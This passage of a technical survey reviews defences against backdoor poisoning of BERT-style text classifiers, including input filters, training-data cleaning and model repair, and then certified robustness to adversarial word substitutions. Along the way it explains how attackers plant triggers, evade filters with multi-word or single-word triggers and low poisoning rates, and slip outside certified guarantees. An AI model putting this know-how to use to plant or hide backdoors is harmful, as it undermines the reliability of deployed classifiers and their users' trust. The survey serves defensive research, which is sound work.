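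Du and colleagues suggest that UOR may have survived ONION because its triggers were repeated. With gradient-chosen triggers inserted three times, the attack still succeeded 94.4% of the time on SST-2. With hand-chosen triggers inserted just as often, success fell from 100% to 66.3%, so the choice of words must matter too. ONION's threshold in this test was zero, so it deleted any word whose removal made the text even slightly more predictable, and clean accuracy fell from 92.0% to 78.3%.

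The attacker can also use several ordinary words and make the trigger work only when all of them appear. Du and colleagues describe a version that uses "friends", "weekend" and "store", placed in a sentence about buying something. During training, the attacker also includes correctly labelled texts that contain all but one of the words, so that a mention of just friends or a weekend doesn't set off the trigger.

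*Defending Against Stealthy Backdoor Attacks* (Sagar, Bhatt and Bidaralli, 2022) tested this attack on a BERT classifier for toxic comments. ONION reduced the attack's success rate from 99.2% to 67.8%, but it also cut clean accuracy from 82.4% to 68.9%. Some of the comments were not in English, which GPT-2 handles badly, so ONION may do better on other data.

Random edits worked better. Replacing 30% of the words, apart from stop words, with synonyms cut the attack's success rate to 27.0% and clean accuracy only to 80.2%. Deleting one letter from 30% of the words cut the success rate to 34.1%. If the trigger has three words, the chance that such an edit misses all three is 0.7³, or 34%, which closely matches the second result. An attacker could respond by using a one-word trigger, which the edit would miss 70% of the time.

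### STRIP, RAP and DAN

Other filters examine how the classifier responds to a text. STRIP makes about 20 copies of the text, replaces random words in each, and measures the entropy of the predictions, which is low when the classifier confidently predicts the same label every time. It flags low entropy because a trigger should keep the label fixed, while predictions for an ordinary review should vary as the words that indicate its label are replaced. This fails when the trigger is a single word, because that word is as likely to be replaced as any other.

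RAP adds one special word to the text instead. The defender chooses a label to protect, such as "not spam", and adjusts the word until adding it lowers that label's probability on clean texts. An ordinary message might fall from 0.95 to 0.70, while a message with a trigger might fall only from 0.99 to 0.98 (these numbers are invented). RAP flags texts whose probability barely falls.

*Expose Backdoors on the Way* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2022) compares these filters with its own, DAN. Like density estimation, one of the filters for rewritten texts, DAN measures how far a text's vector lies from the centre of a class of clean texts. It does this for the CLS vector after every layer of BERT, whereas density estimation uses only the final vector. M_i(x) is the distance from a text x to the nearest class centre in layer i.

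Distances in different layers have different scales, so DAN subtracts the average distance of clean texts, μ_i, and divides by the standard deviation, σ_i. The text's score is the largest result over all layers:

score(x) = max_i (M_i(x) − μ_i) / σ_i

Suppose clean texts have an average distance of 700 in layer 6, with a standard deviation of 50, and the new text has a distance of 1,000. The new text is 6 standard deviations above the average, so its score for that layer is 6. In layer 12, the last layer, suppose the average is 800, the standard deviation is 100 and the new text's distance is 850, which gives a score of 0.5. DAN uses the higher score, 6, and flags the text, even though its distance in the last layer is close to normal.

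Under some attacks, a middle layer of BERT can separate trigger texts from clean ones much better than the last layer does. With Kurita, Michel and Neubig's attack on SST-2, distances in layer 6 separated the two with an AUC of 99%, while the AUC in the last layer was 52%, barely better than chance. A version of DAN that used only the last layer missed 70% of trigger texts on average over four attacks, compared with 0.8% for the full version.

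The table shows the share of trigger texts that each filter caught on SST-2. Chen and colleagues set every filter to flag 5% of clean texts with the protected label, but the actual false positive rates ranged from about 4% to 9%.

| Attack on BERT | STRIP | ONION | RAP | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word in training data | 2.0% | 82.6% | 99.4% | 100% |
| Sentence in training data | 8.1% | 0% | 56.4% | 99.7% |
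| Kurita and colleagues' weight poisoning | 80.4% | 54.1% | 97.2% | 97.2% |
| Layer-wise weight poisoning | 0% | 58.7% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Average of five attacks planted with Yelp reviews, after fine-tuning on SST-2 | 23.1% | 43.5% | 20.9% | 100% |

The last row matters most to a developer who downloads a model and fine-tunes it. RAP's performance collapses there because fine-tuning on clean texts weakens the trigger. The special word then lowers the probability for trigger texts too, so they look like clean texts.

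DAN did worse in some tests, missing 30% of trigger texts on a Twitter dataset when the attacker had changed only the trigger word's vector, and 45% on DeBERTa with a sentence trigger. Chen and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about DAN and trains the model to keep trigger texts close to clean ones. DAN then missed 1.5% of texts with a rare-word trigger and 10.2% of those with a sentence trigger. The attacker made trigger texts resemble clean ones in most layers but not in all of them at once, and DAN can detect a trigger text that stands out in only one layer. DAN's designers ran these tests themselves, and a more determined attacker might do better.

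Zhang and colleagues retested ONION and RAP on BERT in 2026, at a poisoning rate of 20%. After ONION, the rare-word attack on SST-2 still succeeded 19.4% of the time and the syntax attack 94.8%, roughly as the earlier results suggested. RAP did far worse than in Chen and colleagues' test, with the rare-word attack still succeeding 74.0% of the time. The two studies measure different things and may have set RAP up differently, but RAP is hard to rely on when it catches 99% of attacks in one study and so few in another.

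### Cleaning the training data

A developer who has the poisoned training set can try to remove the poisoned texts before training. WeDef relies on most poisoned texts having the wrong label. It starts with a classifier trained without the labels, using only the class names or a few typical words such as "good" for positive reviews. This classifier makes many mistakes, but the attacker's false labels don't affect it.

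WeDef compares the classifier's answers with the labels in the training set. Suppose the set has 1,000 texts, 50 of them poisoned, and the classifier is right 80% of the time. It agrees with the labels of about 760 of the 950 clean texts. For the poisoned texts, it agrees with the false label only when it makes a mistake, which happens about 10 times. The 770 texts on which it agrees therefore contain 10 poisoned ones, so the poisoning rate has fallen from 5% to 1.3%. In general, with a poisoning rate of ε and two labels, a classifier of accuracy A leaves a rate of

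1 / ( 1 + [(1 − ε)/ε] × [A/(1 − A)] )

Training on those 770 texts alone would leave out 190 clean ones, many of them difficult examples that a good classifier should learn from. WeDef recovers some of them by training a second classifier on the accepted texts and using it to recheck the rejected ones. It then trains BERT as a detector to tell the most suspicious texts from the most reliable ones. The detector can learn to recognise the trigger itself, whether it is a word or a sentence pattern. WeDef trains the final classifier on the texts the detector accepts.

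Jin, Wang and Shang compared WeDef with ONION and two methods that look for trigger words. BFClass uses ELECTRA to find suspicious words in the training set and checks whether they are associated with one label. The label-flip method inserts each word of the vocabulary into 100 clean texts and treats the word as a trigger if more than 90% of the labels change. The table gives the attack success rate on SST-2 after each defence.

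| Defence | Words | Sentences | Syntax |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.6% | 99.9% | 96.5% |
| ONION | 27.7% | 83.5% | 93.5% |
| BFClass | 12.0% | 99.7% | 96.3% |
| Label-flip method | 13.1% | 99.9% | 96.2% |
| WeDef | 6.9% | 8.5% | 17.2% |
| Training without the poisoned texts | 12.7% | 14.9% | 12.5% |

BFClass and the label-flip method work as well as perfect cleaning when the trigger is a word, but fail against other triggers. WeDef handled all three attacks with a clean accuracy of 90.4% to 91.1%, though its success depends heavily on the first classifier. These figures come from a version that uses class names and a fairly advanced method. With a simpler version that uses two typical words per class, the syntax attack still succeeded 60.0% of the time.

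The simpler version also shows that an attack can work with very few poisoned texts. On AG News it reduced the share of texts with a trigger sentence from 5% to 0.27%, or roughly 255 out of 94,000. Even with 95% of the poison removed, the attack succeeded 88.7% of the time against BERT trained on that set. The better version left about 75 such texts, and the success rate fell to 4.8%.

WeDef cannot stop clean-label attacks, as its designers acknowledge, because their labels are correct. Kirci and Gursoy's method might even partly imitate the mistakes WeDef expects. A weak classifier would probably disagree with the labels of many hard texts, but WeDef's later steps deliberately bring such texts back.

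### Repairing the model

When the weights are already poisoned, the developer has to change the model. Fine-pruning removes neurons that clean texts hardly activate, on the assumption that the trigger relies on them, and then fine-tunes the rest. Du and colleagues tried this against UOR, removing between 20% and 99% of the neurons, and also tried resetting BERT's top layers, but neither method worked. They suggest that the lower layers had mapped the trigger to a distinctive vector, so changes higher up could alter which label the trigger produced without removing its effect.

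A newer method repairs individual attention heads, the parts of a layer that each calculate their own mixture of the tokens. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, observed that a trigger makes many heads concentrate on the same tokens. In Llama 2, a generative language model, the 99th percentile of the similarity between heads was 0.915 on clean texts and 0.992 on texts with a rare-word trigger.

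For each head, the method combines its highest similarity to any other head, s, with its gradient G, which shows how strongly the head affects the loss:

safety = 1 − [ α s + (1 − α) G / G_max ]

The method treats heads with low safety as suspicious and trains them to match the average attention pattern of the safe heads. It then fine-tunes the model on a few clean texts, with a learning rate 40 times lower for the suspicious heads so that they do not relearn the trigger.

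Jin, Li and colleagues compared it on BERT with fine-pruning and two other repairs. MEFT trains the model to make less confident predictions, which weakens the link between trigger and label, and PURE removes attention heads that focus on a single token. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Repair | SST-2, rare word | SST-2, syntax | AG News, rare word | AG News, syntax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
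| None | 99.7% | 94.2% | 99.1% | 95.0% |
| Fine-pruning | 26.4% | 36.5% | 21.2% | 29.0% |
| MEFT | 15.2% | 38.1% | 16.4% | 12.5% |
| PURE | 17.0% | 35.3% | 18.2% | 33.7% |
| Attention-head repair | 11.2% | 15.7% | 9.9% | 11.4% |

After attention-head repair, clean accuracy was within two points of the original in all four cases. Both stages, fine-tuning and matching the heads, were necessary. On SST-2 with a rare word as the trigger, fine-tuning alone left an attack success rate of 53.4%. Matching the heads alone reduced it to 18.4% but cut clean accuracy from 92.7% to 83.4%.

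The repair starts when an incoming text makes the heads unusually similar, so the defender has to encounter the trigger first. This suits a service that processes texts in batches and can wait for the repaired model. Fine-pruning did much better here than against UOR, possibly because UOR plants its triggers more deeply.

BadLLM-TG, from March 2026, tries to identify the trigger and then trains the classifier to ignore it. The method first estimates the attacker's target label from the texts whose predicted probabilities vary the most during early training, because a model tends to learn poisoned texts unusually fast. A large language model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, then proposes a possible trigger based on texts with that label. The method adds this trigger to texts with other labels and uses the poisoned classifier's responses to improve the language model's instructions over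 several rounds. Finally, the defender adds the recovered trigger to the training texts and retrains the classifier.

In one example, Llama identified the abbreviation "cf" in the poisoned reviews as a possible trigger and added it to the start of a clean review. The classifier's two output scores went from 2.5 and −2.9 to −2.7 and 3.0, which reversed the label and confirmed that "cf" was a trigger.

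These are the results for BERT on SST-2, with a poisoning rate of 20%:

| Trigger | Success before | Success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 95.9% | 14.8% | 91.5% | 91.1% |
| Sentence | 99.2% | 0.9% | 91.6% | 88.2% |
| Biblical style | 70.1% | 25.1% | 91.4% | 89.0% |
| Syntax | 94.6% | 14.4% | 90.6% | 70.3% |

Zhang and colleagues claim that the method preserves the model's usefulness, but clean accuracy fell by 20 points for the syntax trigger. The 0.9% for the sentence trigger is also oddly low, since even BERT without a planted trigger mislabels more than a tenth of SST-2 texts in Jin, Wang and Shang's tests. Retraining may have taught the classifier to avoid the target label whenever the trigger sentence appears.

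In the same comparison, another defence, MuScleLoRA, which makes the model prioritise learning the ordinary task over the trigger, had very uneven results. On AG News, it cut the attack success rate to 3.1% for Biblical-style triggers but left it at 99.96% for sentence triggers.

### What the defender must have

Which of these defences a developer can use depends on where the poison came from.

| Defence | Clean texts | Training set | Access to the model |
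|---|---|---|---|
| ONION | Some, to set the threshold | No | Outputs only, plus GPT-2 |
| STRIP | Some, to set the threshold | No | Output probabilities |
| RAP | A small set | No | Weights, to adjust the special word |
| DAN | A small set | No | Vectors from every layer |
| WeDef | None, only class names or typical words | All of it | Trains a new model |
| Fine-pruning | A small set | No | Weights |
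| Attention-head repair | A few, plus a text with the trigger | No | Weights and gradients |
| BadLLM-TG | None | All of it | Retrains the model, with help from a 70-billion-parameter one |

A developer who downloads a poisoned model does not have the attacker's data and so cannot use WeDef or BadLLM-TG. DAN and attention-head repair would suit that developer better. Someone who collects training texts from the web has the whole set but may not know which texts are clean enough to calibrate DAN. Paraphrasing every input, as in *Reformulation is All You Need*, requires neither clean texts nor the model's weights.

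### Who chooses the trigger and the poisoning rate

In all these experiments, the researchers choose the trigger and how many texts contain it. A high success rate therefore shows that an attacker with that much control could manipulate the classifier's output. The experiments don't measure how often attackers have that much control, or how many public datasets and models contain a trigger.

The poisoning rates for the syntax and style attacks are particularly high. A rate of 20% on SST-2 means altering almost 1,400 training sentences, and someone who could do that might have easier ways to do harm. At 2%, with correct labels, the syntax attack succeeded only 36% to 55% of the time. Attacks that insert words or sentences need far fewer poisoned texts, such as the 255 used on AG News.

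The poisoning rate also affects the defences, because a pattern is easier to find when a fifth of the training set contains it. Zhang and colleagues tested BadLLM-TG at rates from 10% to 40%, so it is unknown whether Llama could recover a trigger that occurs in one text in a hundred. Low rates also weaken the attack, but the AG News result suggests that at some rates the attack still works and the poison is hard to find.

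The choice of trigger matters even more. The same few fragments, such as "cf" and "bb", recur from paper to paper, and a defence that does very well against them can fail when the trigger is a whole sentence. Shared benchmarks such as OpenBackdoor and TrojAI make it harder for researchers to choose triggers that suit their own method, and TextGuard is designed to provide a guarantee that does not depend on one particular trigger. An attacker who reads the papers can still choose a trigger that none of them tested.

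After trying to repair a model they suspect has been poisoned, a developer can measure its clean accuracy but cannot calculate the attack success rate without knowing the trigger.

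## Mathematical guarantees and their limits

A mathematical guarantee covers every change in a stated set, such as every way of replacing two words, so it doesn't depend on knowing the attack.

Certified accuracy is the share of test texts that the classifier labels correctly and for which a proof shows that no change in the allowed set can alter the label. Worst-case accuracy for changes in that set is at least the certified accuracy and at most the accuracy under any attack that uses only those changes. If certified accuracy is 60% and the best known attack leaves accuracy at 75%, worst-case accuracy is between 60% and 75%.

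Ye, Gong and Liu (2020) report in *SAFER* that TextFooler cut ordinary BERT's accuracy on IMDB from 91% to 20.1%. Their defended BERT has a certified accuracy of 87.35%, even if the attacker may replace every word in a review. This guarantee holds only if each replacement comes from a synonym list that the defender knows in advance.

### Interval bounds

Two groups, one led by Robin Jia, published the first guarantees against word swaps in 2019. Their method finds the lowest and highest value of each coordinate across the vectors of a word and its synonyms. It then calculates, layer by layer, how much these ranges can change the output.

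Suppose a word has the vector (0.6, 0.2) and its only synonym has (0.2, 0.6). Both numbers then range from 0.2 to 0.6. For a layer that computes h = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the lowest possible h uses the lowest x wherever the weight is positive and the highest x wherever it is negative. The highest h uses the opposite ends. If the layer computes

h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂

then h₁ lies between 0.4 and 1.2, and h₂ between −0.4 and 0.4.

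The bounds become loose at the next layer. Suppose that layer computes the score h₁ − h₂, which equals 2x₂ and so lies between 0.4 and 1.2. The interval method keeps only the separate ranges of h₁ and h₂, not the relationship between them. It therefore combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂, and vice versa, and gets a range from 0 to 1.6. If the classifier needs a score above 0.2 to answer "positive", the method can't certify the text, although both words give a score of at least 0.4.

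Here one step made the range twice as wide as it should be. If that happened in each of BERT-base's 12 layers, the final range would be about 4,000 times too wide. Self-attention adds to the problem because it multiplies uncertain vectors by uncertain weights and spreads the uncertainty from one token to all the others. Synonyms also split unevenly into tokens, which is an obstacle here as it is for ASCC.

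Developers can train a network to keep its intervals narrow, but this lowers accuracy. In *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, Bouri and Saoud (2025) report that clean accuracy on IMDB fell from 89.7% with ordinary training to 81.7% for a convolutional network, and from 89.1% to 77.6% for a recurrent one.

### Voting over random synonyms

Randomised smoothing treats the classifier as a black box, so it works with BERT. It makes many random versions of a text, classifies each one, and returns the most common label. If f is the original classifier and T(x) a random version of the text x, the smoothed classifier is

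g(x) = the label c with the highest probability P[ f(T(x)) = c ]

*SAFER* makes random versions of a text by replacing each word with one drawn from a list of related words. The proof relies on a word and its synonym having overlapping lists. Many random versions of a text altered with synonyms are therefore equally likely to arise from the original, and the classifier gives each of these the same label whichever text it came from.

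For each word, let o be the smallest share of its list that also appears in the list of any synonym the attacker could use. If the attacker may change R words, no label's share of the vote can move by more than

q = 1 − o₁ × o₂ × … × o_R

where the product runs over the R words with the smallest overlaps. The label is safe if the winner leads the runner-up by more than 2q. With two replaceable words and overlaps of 0.95 and 0.90, q is 0.145, so a vote of 70% to 30% is enough.

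The guarantee appears hard to obtain for a long review in which the attacker may change every word. With 50 replaceable words and an overlap of 0.99 for each, q is already 0.39, and the winner needs almost 90% of the vote. Ye and colleagues reduce this problem by building the lists from chains of synonyms. If a chain-linked group has at most 100 words, every word in it has the same list and the overlap is exactly 1, so only words from larger groups add to q and weaken the guarantee.

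The results therefore depend heavily on the maximum list size. For a convolutional network on IMDB, a limit of 20 gave a clean accuracy of 88.5% but a certified accuracy of 65.6%. At 100, the figures were 88.1% and 81.2%. At 1,000, the random replacements were so different from the original words that clean accuracy fell to 67.5% and certified accuracy to 65.1%.

These are the certified accuracies that Ye and colleagues report when the attacker may replace every word with a listed synonym:

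| Method | Classifier | IMDB | Amazon reviews, five labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds (Jia's group) | Convolutional network | 79.7% | 14.0% |
| SAFER | Convolutional network | 81.2% | 24.9% |
| SAFER | BERT | 87.4% | Not reported |

The Amazon results show how little a guarantee can be worth on a harder task, even when it beats the alternative.

A review has too many random versions to run them all, so Ye and colleagues sampled 5,000 per text. With two labels, they required the lead to exceed 2q by 4.6 percentage points to allow for sampling error. This keeps the chance of wrongly certifying a text at 1% or less.

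Certifying one long review takes 5,000 runs of BERT. At the speed and price that Valdes Gonzalez measured for BERT, that would take 40 minutes, and certifying a million such reviews would cost about $125,000, nearly 60 times as much as labelling them with the more expensive prompted model. Graphics processors would shorten the wait, and an ordinary prediction needs fewer runs than a certificate. But a service still has to take a vote, because the proof applies to the vote and not to a single run of BERT.

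### Voting over masked copies

*SAFER* assumes that the defender knows the attacker's synonym list. Zeng, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, drop this assumption. Their method, RanMASK, makes copies of the input, hides most of the words in each at random, and takes a vote over the classifier's predictions. BERT learned to work with hidden words during pretraining, and further training on masked texts prepares it for the task.

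If a copy hides every word the attacker changed, it is identical to the corresponding copy of the original text. Only copies that show at least one changed word can vote differently. For a text of h words with k left visible and d changed, the share of such copies is

Δ = 1 − C(h − d, k) / C(h, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 50 words, 5 visible and 2 changed, the chance that the first changed word is hidden is 45/50, and the chance that the second is hidden too is then 44/49. This gives

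Δ = 1 − (45 × 44) / (50 × 49) ≈ 0.19

In the worst case, all of these copies switch from the correct label to a wrong one. The correct label keeps its majority if its original share of the vote is above 0.5 + 0.19, or about 0.69.

The same calculation gives the vote share needed for other numbers of changed words in a 50-word text:

| Words changed | Vote share needed, 5 words visible | Vote share needed, 10 words visible |
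|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.996 |
| 5 | 0.92 | Impossible |
| 7 | Impossible | Impossible |

Hiding more words strengthens the guarantee but leaves the classifier less text to use. A 20-word sentence with 90% of its words hidden has only two left, and Zeng and colleagues found it hard or even impossible to train a classifier on SST-2 at that rate. In their two main results, they certified over 50% of AG News texts against any change to five words, but reached that level on SST-2 only for changes to two words. That difficulty in training probably explains much of the difference.

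The vote again has to rely on a sample of the possible copies. In the journal version, Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023) give 1,860,480 as the number of ways to hide 5 words out of 20, but this counts each set of five words once for every possible order. The correct number is 15,504. A classifier could run on all of those copies, but a 50-word text with five visible words has over two million.

A more serious problem is that the published certificates use a weaker test than the one above. Zeng and colleagues multiply Δ by a factor β and require

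vote share − βΔ > 0.5

Here β is the share of correct votes among the copies that show at least one changed word. The idea is sound, because changing a copy that was already misclassified can't reduce the correct label's votes. But β depends on which words the attacker changes. Zeng and colleagues estimated it by picking positions at random, found it almost equal to the overall vote share, and used that share instead. In the 50-word example, this lowers the required share from 0.69 to 0.62.

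A real attacker would pick the words that matter most. Suppose the correct label has 65% of the vote, and every copy that shows either of two key words votes for it. For those two words, β is 1, and changing them could reduce the share to 46%. The approximate test would still certify the text, because 0.65 − 0.65 × 0.19 is about 0.53. The results for five and two words therefore depend on an assumption about the attacker. A strict guarantee would not need that assumption, and its figures would be lower.

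RanMASK's set of permitted changes is also too broad in one respect. It usefully includes misspellings, but it also includes replacing "superb" with "dreadful", which can change the correct label. Two words can express the whole opinion in a short film review, so a very high certified accuracy would be a concern, because the classifier would be keeping its prediction even when the opinion had been reversed.

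### Attacks outside the guarantee

A guarantee holds only for the input changes it certifies. In Bouri and Saoud's 2025 comparison, BERT with SAFER has 9.5% accuracy under TextFooler on IMDB, slightly below the 10.3% for undefended BERT. This does not contradict the certified 87.35%, since TextFooler's usual settings allow looser synonyms than the list Ye and colleagues used, and many of its replacements probably fell outside the certified set.

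BERT with RanMASK scored 22.0% in the same comparison. RanMASK's certified set allows any replacement words but limits their number. TextFooler can exceed that limit, as it did in Jin and colleagues' experiment, where it changed about 13 words per IMDB review.

Neither guarantee covers a universal trigger added to a text, because both compare the original and altered texts position by position and assume that they have the same length. If an attacker puts three extra words in front of a review, neither proof applies, however high the certified accuracy is.

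*CERT-ED* (2024) covers added words by deleting each token independently with a fixed probability, instead of masking tokens. Its guarantee is for edit distance, which counts insertions, deletions and replacements. Suppose the deletion probability is 0.9 and an attacker adds three tokens. All three are deleted from 0.9³, or 73%, of the copies, and those copies have the same distribution as copies of the original text. The correct label therefore keeps at least 73% of its old share of the vote, and it keeps its majority if that share was above 69%. With seven added tokens, this simple argument gives no guarantee for any text, because fewer than half of the copies would lose all seven.

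A deletion rate of 0.9 leaves one token on average from a ten-token sentence, so a single rate is unlikely to suit all texts. *AdaptDel* (2025) makes the rate adaptable. Researchers are also applying smoothing to large language models. *CluCERT* (2025), for example, masks random words and fills the gaps with similar ones.

*Text-CRS* (2023) treats an inserted word as a combination of two changes, one to the word vectors and one to the word order. If the text ends in empty padding positions, the attacker in effect fills one of them with the new word and then moves that word into place. The method adds random noise to the vectors and the order, and derives a limit for each.

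When the noise in the vectors is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the label is safe against any shift of total length up to

R = (σ/2) [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ]

where p_A and p_B are the vote shares of the top two labels, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. A vote of 90% to 10% gives a radius of 1.28σ. More noise widens the radius if the vote stays the same, but it also makes the texts harder to classify. Since the limit is a distance between vectors, it may include some added words and exclude others.

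### Guarantees against poisoned training data

Planted triggers require a different kind of proof because the attacker has influenced the training as well as the input. TextGuard assigns every word in the vocabulary to one of several groups and splits each training text by group. It trains a separate classifier on each group's words and combines the classifiers' predictions by vote.

With nine groups, a trigger made of the fragments "cf" and "bb" can appear in the inputs of at most two classifiers. The other seven receive the same words with or without the trigger, so their votes don't change. If the classifiers label a complaint negative by seven votes to two, adding the trigger can at worst make it five to four. With two labels, a trigger of t different words can't change the result if the winning label leads by more than 2t votes.

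The proof holds even if the defender doesn't know the trigger, but the trigger has to be short. The four words in "I watched this movie" could affect four of the nine classifiers, so only a unanimous vote would be safe. A trigger based on a sentence pattern or writing style has no small set of words to isolate. False labels can also make all nine classifiers less accurate. The proof guarantees only that the trigger won't change the predicted label, which may already be wrong.

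### Growth bounds

Bouri and Saoud's own method returns to bounds on the network itself. They calculate a growth bound matrix M, in which each entry is an upper limit on how fast one output can change in response to one input number. If an attack shifts the inputs by δ₁, …, δ_n, output i changes by at most

M_i1 |δ₁| + … + M_in |δ_n|

With limits of 2 and 0.5 and shifts of 0.1 and 0.2, the output can change by at most 0.3. If two labels' scores can each change by at most 0.3, a lead of more than 0.6 can't be overturned. During training, the method adds the sum of all the entries to the loss, which pushes the network towards smaller responses.

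Bouri and Saoud derive M for convolutional networks, LSTMs and S4, a newer type of sequence model, but not for BERT. In their BERT experiments, a pretrained BERT with fixed parameters supplies the word vectors, and a smaller network trained on top of it classifies the text. The bound therefore covers only the smaller network. Swapping one word changes the vectors of all the tokens as they pass through BERT's 12 layers, and M does not limit that change.

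The results under attack are nonetheless very good. The table gives the figures for BERT on IMDB, with 500 reviews attacked:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 10.3% |
| SAFER | 93.5% | 9.5% |
| RanMASK | 93.2% | 22.0% |
| FreeLB++ | 93.2% | 45.3% |
| Text-CRS | 91.5% | 84.4% |
| Growth bounds | 92.1% | 90.6% |

The 90.6% is accuracy under one attack and carries no guarantee. The comparison also leaves out the same smaller network on top of BERT without the growth bounds, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the bounds.

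The paper's claim of "84.3% certified robust accuracy" on IMDB has a similar problem. The number matches the accuracy of its non-BERT networks under PSO, a word-swap attack that searches many combinations at once. Two other synonym attacks reduced the same networks to between 76% and 78%, which could not happen if the 84.3% were certified for the changes those attacks make. For the LSTM, the method also calculates M only for the last step in each reading direction, so a full proof would still have to follow the effect of earlier words through all the previous steps.

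Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, add limits on the second derivatives, which measure how quickly the network's sensitivity changes. They cover only LSTMs and convolutional networks and report no results for BERT. Their formula adds a non-negative term to the 2025 limit. That limit already held for every input, so the new one cannot be tighter, although they claim tighter certified robustness in the abstract. Penalising the second derivatives may still make training more effective.

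The headline result, "90.7% certified robust accuracy" on a dataset of Yahoo! Answers questions in ten topics, is again accuracy under the PSO attack. Bouri and colleagues measured it only on texts the network had labelled correctly before the attack. Because the network's accuracy on unaltered texts was 63.3%, its accuracy under attack was about 57% of all texts. They compare the 90.7% with 67.3% for the 2025 method. The earlier paper reports the same 67.3%, but it describes attacking randomly sampled texts and doesn't mention excluding those the network had already mislabelled. If the 67.3% includes those texts, the older method was about ten points better.

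## Comparisons of models and defences on shared benchmarks

TextFooler reduces ordinary BERT's accuracy on IMDB to 7.7% in the experiments of Li, Zhou and colleagues, 13.6% in those of Jin and colleagues, and 24.5% in those of Zhu, Liu and colleagues. Papers that use this attack and dataset differ in their synonym lists, edit limits, query limits and samples of test texts. The 17-point gap is larger than the gain from many defences, so a defence can seem better than another only because its designers ran an easier version of the attack.

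### Eleven defences under the same attacks

In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, every attack has to obey four limits:

- The altered text must score at least 0.84 for similarity to the original, according to a separate sentence encoder.
- The attack may try at most 50 substitutes for each word.
- It may change at most 30% of the words in an AG News item and 10% of those in an IMDB review.
- It may use at most 50 queries per word of text, which is about 2,200 for an average news item and 10,400 for an average review.

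The researchers loosened each limit on substitutes and changed words until the attacks on undefended BERT gained little more. They then trained BERT with eleven defences and ran three attacks anew against each defended model, on 1,000 test texts per dataset. Defences that need a synonym list had to use a different one from the attackers', but the two lists overlap. About 70% of the words in the defenders' list also appear in the attackers' list, which contains 73% of the defenders' synonyms for those words.

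The table gives accuracy on clean text and under two of the attacks. Data augmentation adds an attack's rewrites to the training set, and MixADA also trains on blends of examples. DNE, the Dirichlet method, mixes the vectors of synonyms.

| Defence | AG News, clean | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, BERT-Attack | IMDB, clean | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 19.1% | 27.2% | 92.1% | 10.3% | 5.8% |
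| Data augmentation | 94.4% | 38.6% | 42.9% | 91.9% | 19.0% | 7.4% |
| MixADA | 94.3% | 37.5% | 39.1% | 91.9% | 19.0% | 7.6% |
| PGD | 94.7% | 24.8% | 39.4% | 93.2% | 26.0% | 21.0% |
| FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6% | 43.9% | 93.0% | 29.4% | 21.7% |
| TAVAT | 94.8% | 31.0% | 45.0% | 93.0% | 28.2% | 19.2% |
| InfoBERT | 95.1% | 31.8% | 42.4% | 92.0% | 19.2% | 11.3% |
| DNE | 93.9% | 28.7% | 42.4% | 90.4% | 28.0% | 27.0% |
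| ASCC | 92.3% | 28.2% | 32.7% | 87.8% | 19.4% | 11.0% |
| SAFER | 94.3% | 31.8% | 39.3% | 91.5% | 39.5% | 38.5% |
| RanMASK | 91.7% | 37.9% | 49.5% | 92.3% | 22.0% | 36.0% |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 41.8% | 93.2% | 45.3% | 39.9% |

FreeLB++, the researchers' own method, has the highest accuracy under attack in every column except BERT-Attack on AG News, including both datasets under the third attack, TextBugger. It is FreeLB without the limit ε on the size of the shift, so after t uphill steps of size α, the shift can have any length up to tα. The researchers used 30 steps for AG News and 10 for IMDB.

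This supports the suspicion that FreeLB's usual shifts are too small to reach real substitute words. PGD improves in the same way. Raising its ε from 0.01 to 1 increased its accuracy on AG News under TextFooler from 21.8% to 45.2% and slightly increased clean accuracy. But Zhu, Liu and colleagues later found that larger steps reduce clean accuracy on SST-2, so short sentences may not allow the same gain. Training also becomes slower, since 30 steps need about ten times as many passes per update as FreeLB's usual three.

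On IMDB, FreeLB++ leads SAFER by only 1.4 points under BERT-Attack, which could be chance with 1,000 texts, although the paper claims that FreeLB++ wins there "by a large margin under all attackers". On AG News, six of the other ten defences beat it under the same attack. Tuning may also explain part of its lead, because the older adversarial training methods ran with settings from their original papers, which mostly aimed at better accuracy on ordinary text. With the larger ε, plain PGD scored 45.3% under BERT-Attack on AG News, higher than FreeLB++.

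### Where the ranking departs from earlier claims

InfoBERT's reported gain of 36.7 points was measured on reused rewrites. Under fresh TextFooler attacks, it gained 12.7 points on AG News and 8.9 on IMDB. However, in 2025 Zhu, Liu and colleagues found a small loss on AG News.

ASCC's accuracy falls much further. Its designers reported 76% to 79% on IMDB with older networks, but BERT with ASCC scores 19.4% here. The two tests used different networks and attacks, but the synonym list also has a large effect. When the researchers gave three defences the attacker's own list, accuracy on AG News under TextFooler rose from 28.2% to 39.0% for ASCC, from 28.7% to 44.9% for DNE and from 31.8% to 46.6% for SAFER.

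TAVAT adds 18 points on IMDB in this comparison, but added only two in its designers' own test. The limit on edits probably explains much of the difference, because TextFooler had to change 17.3% of the words on average to defeat TAVAT in the earlier test and was allowed to change only 10% here. Testing every defence under the same rules is fair in one sense, but the rules still favour some defences over others.

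Bouri and Saoud's 2025 comparison lists SAFER's accuracy under TextFooler on IMDB as 9.5%, but the 2021 figure is 39.5%. The 9.5% may be a copying error, since their figures for undefended BERT, RanMASK and FreeLB++ match the 2021 ones to the decimal. If so, SAFER gives considerable protection even against substitutes its guarantee doesn't cover.

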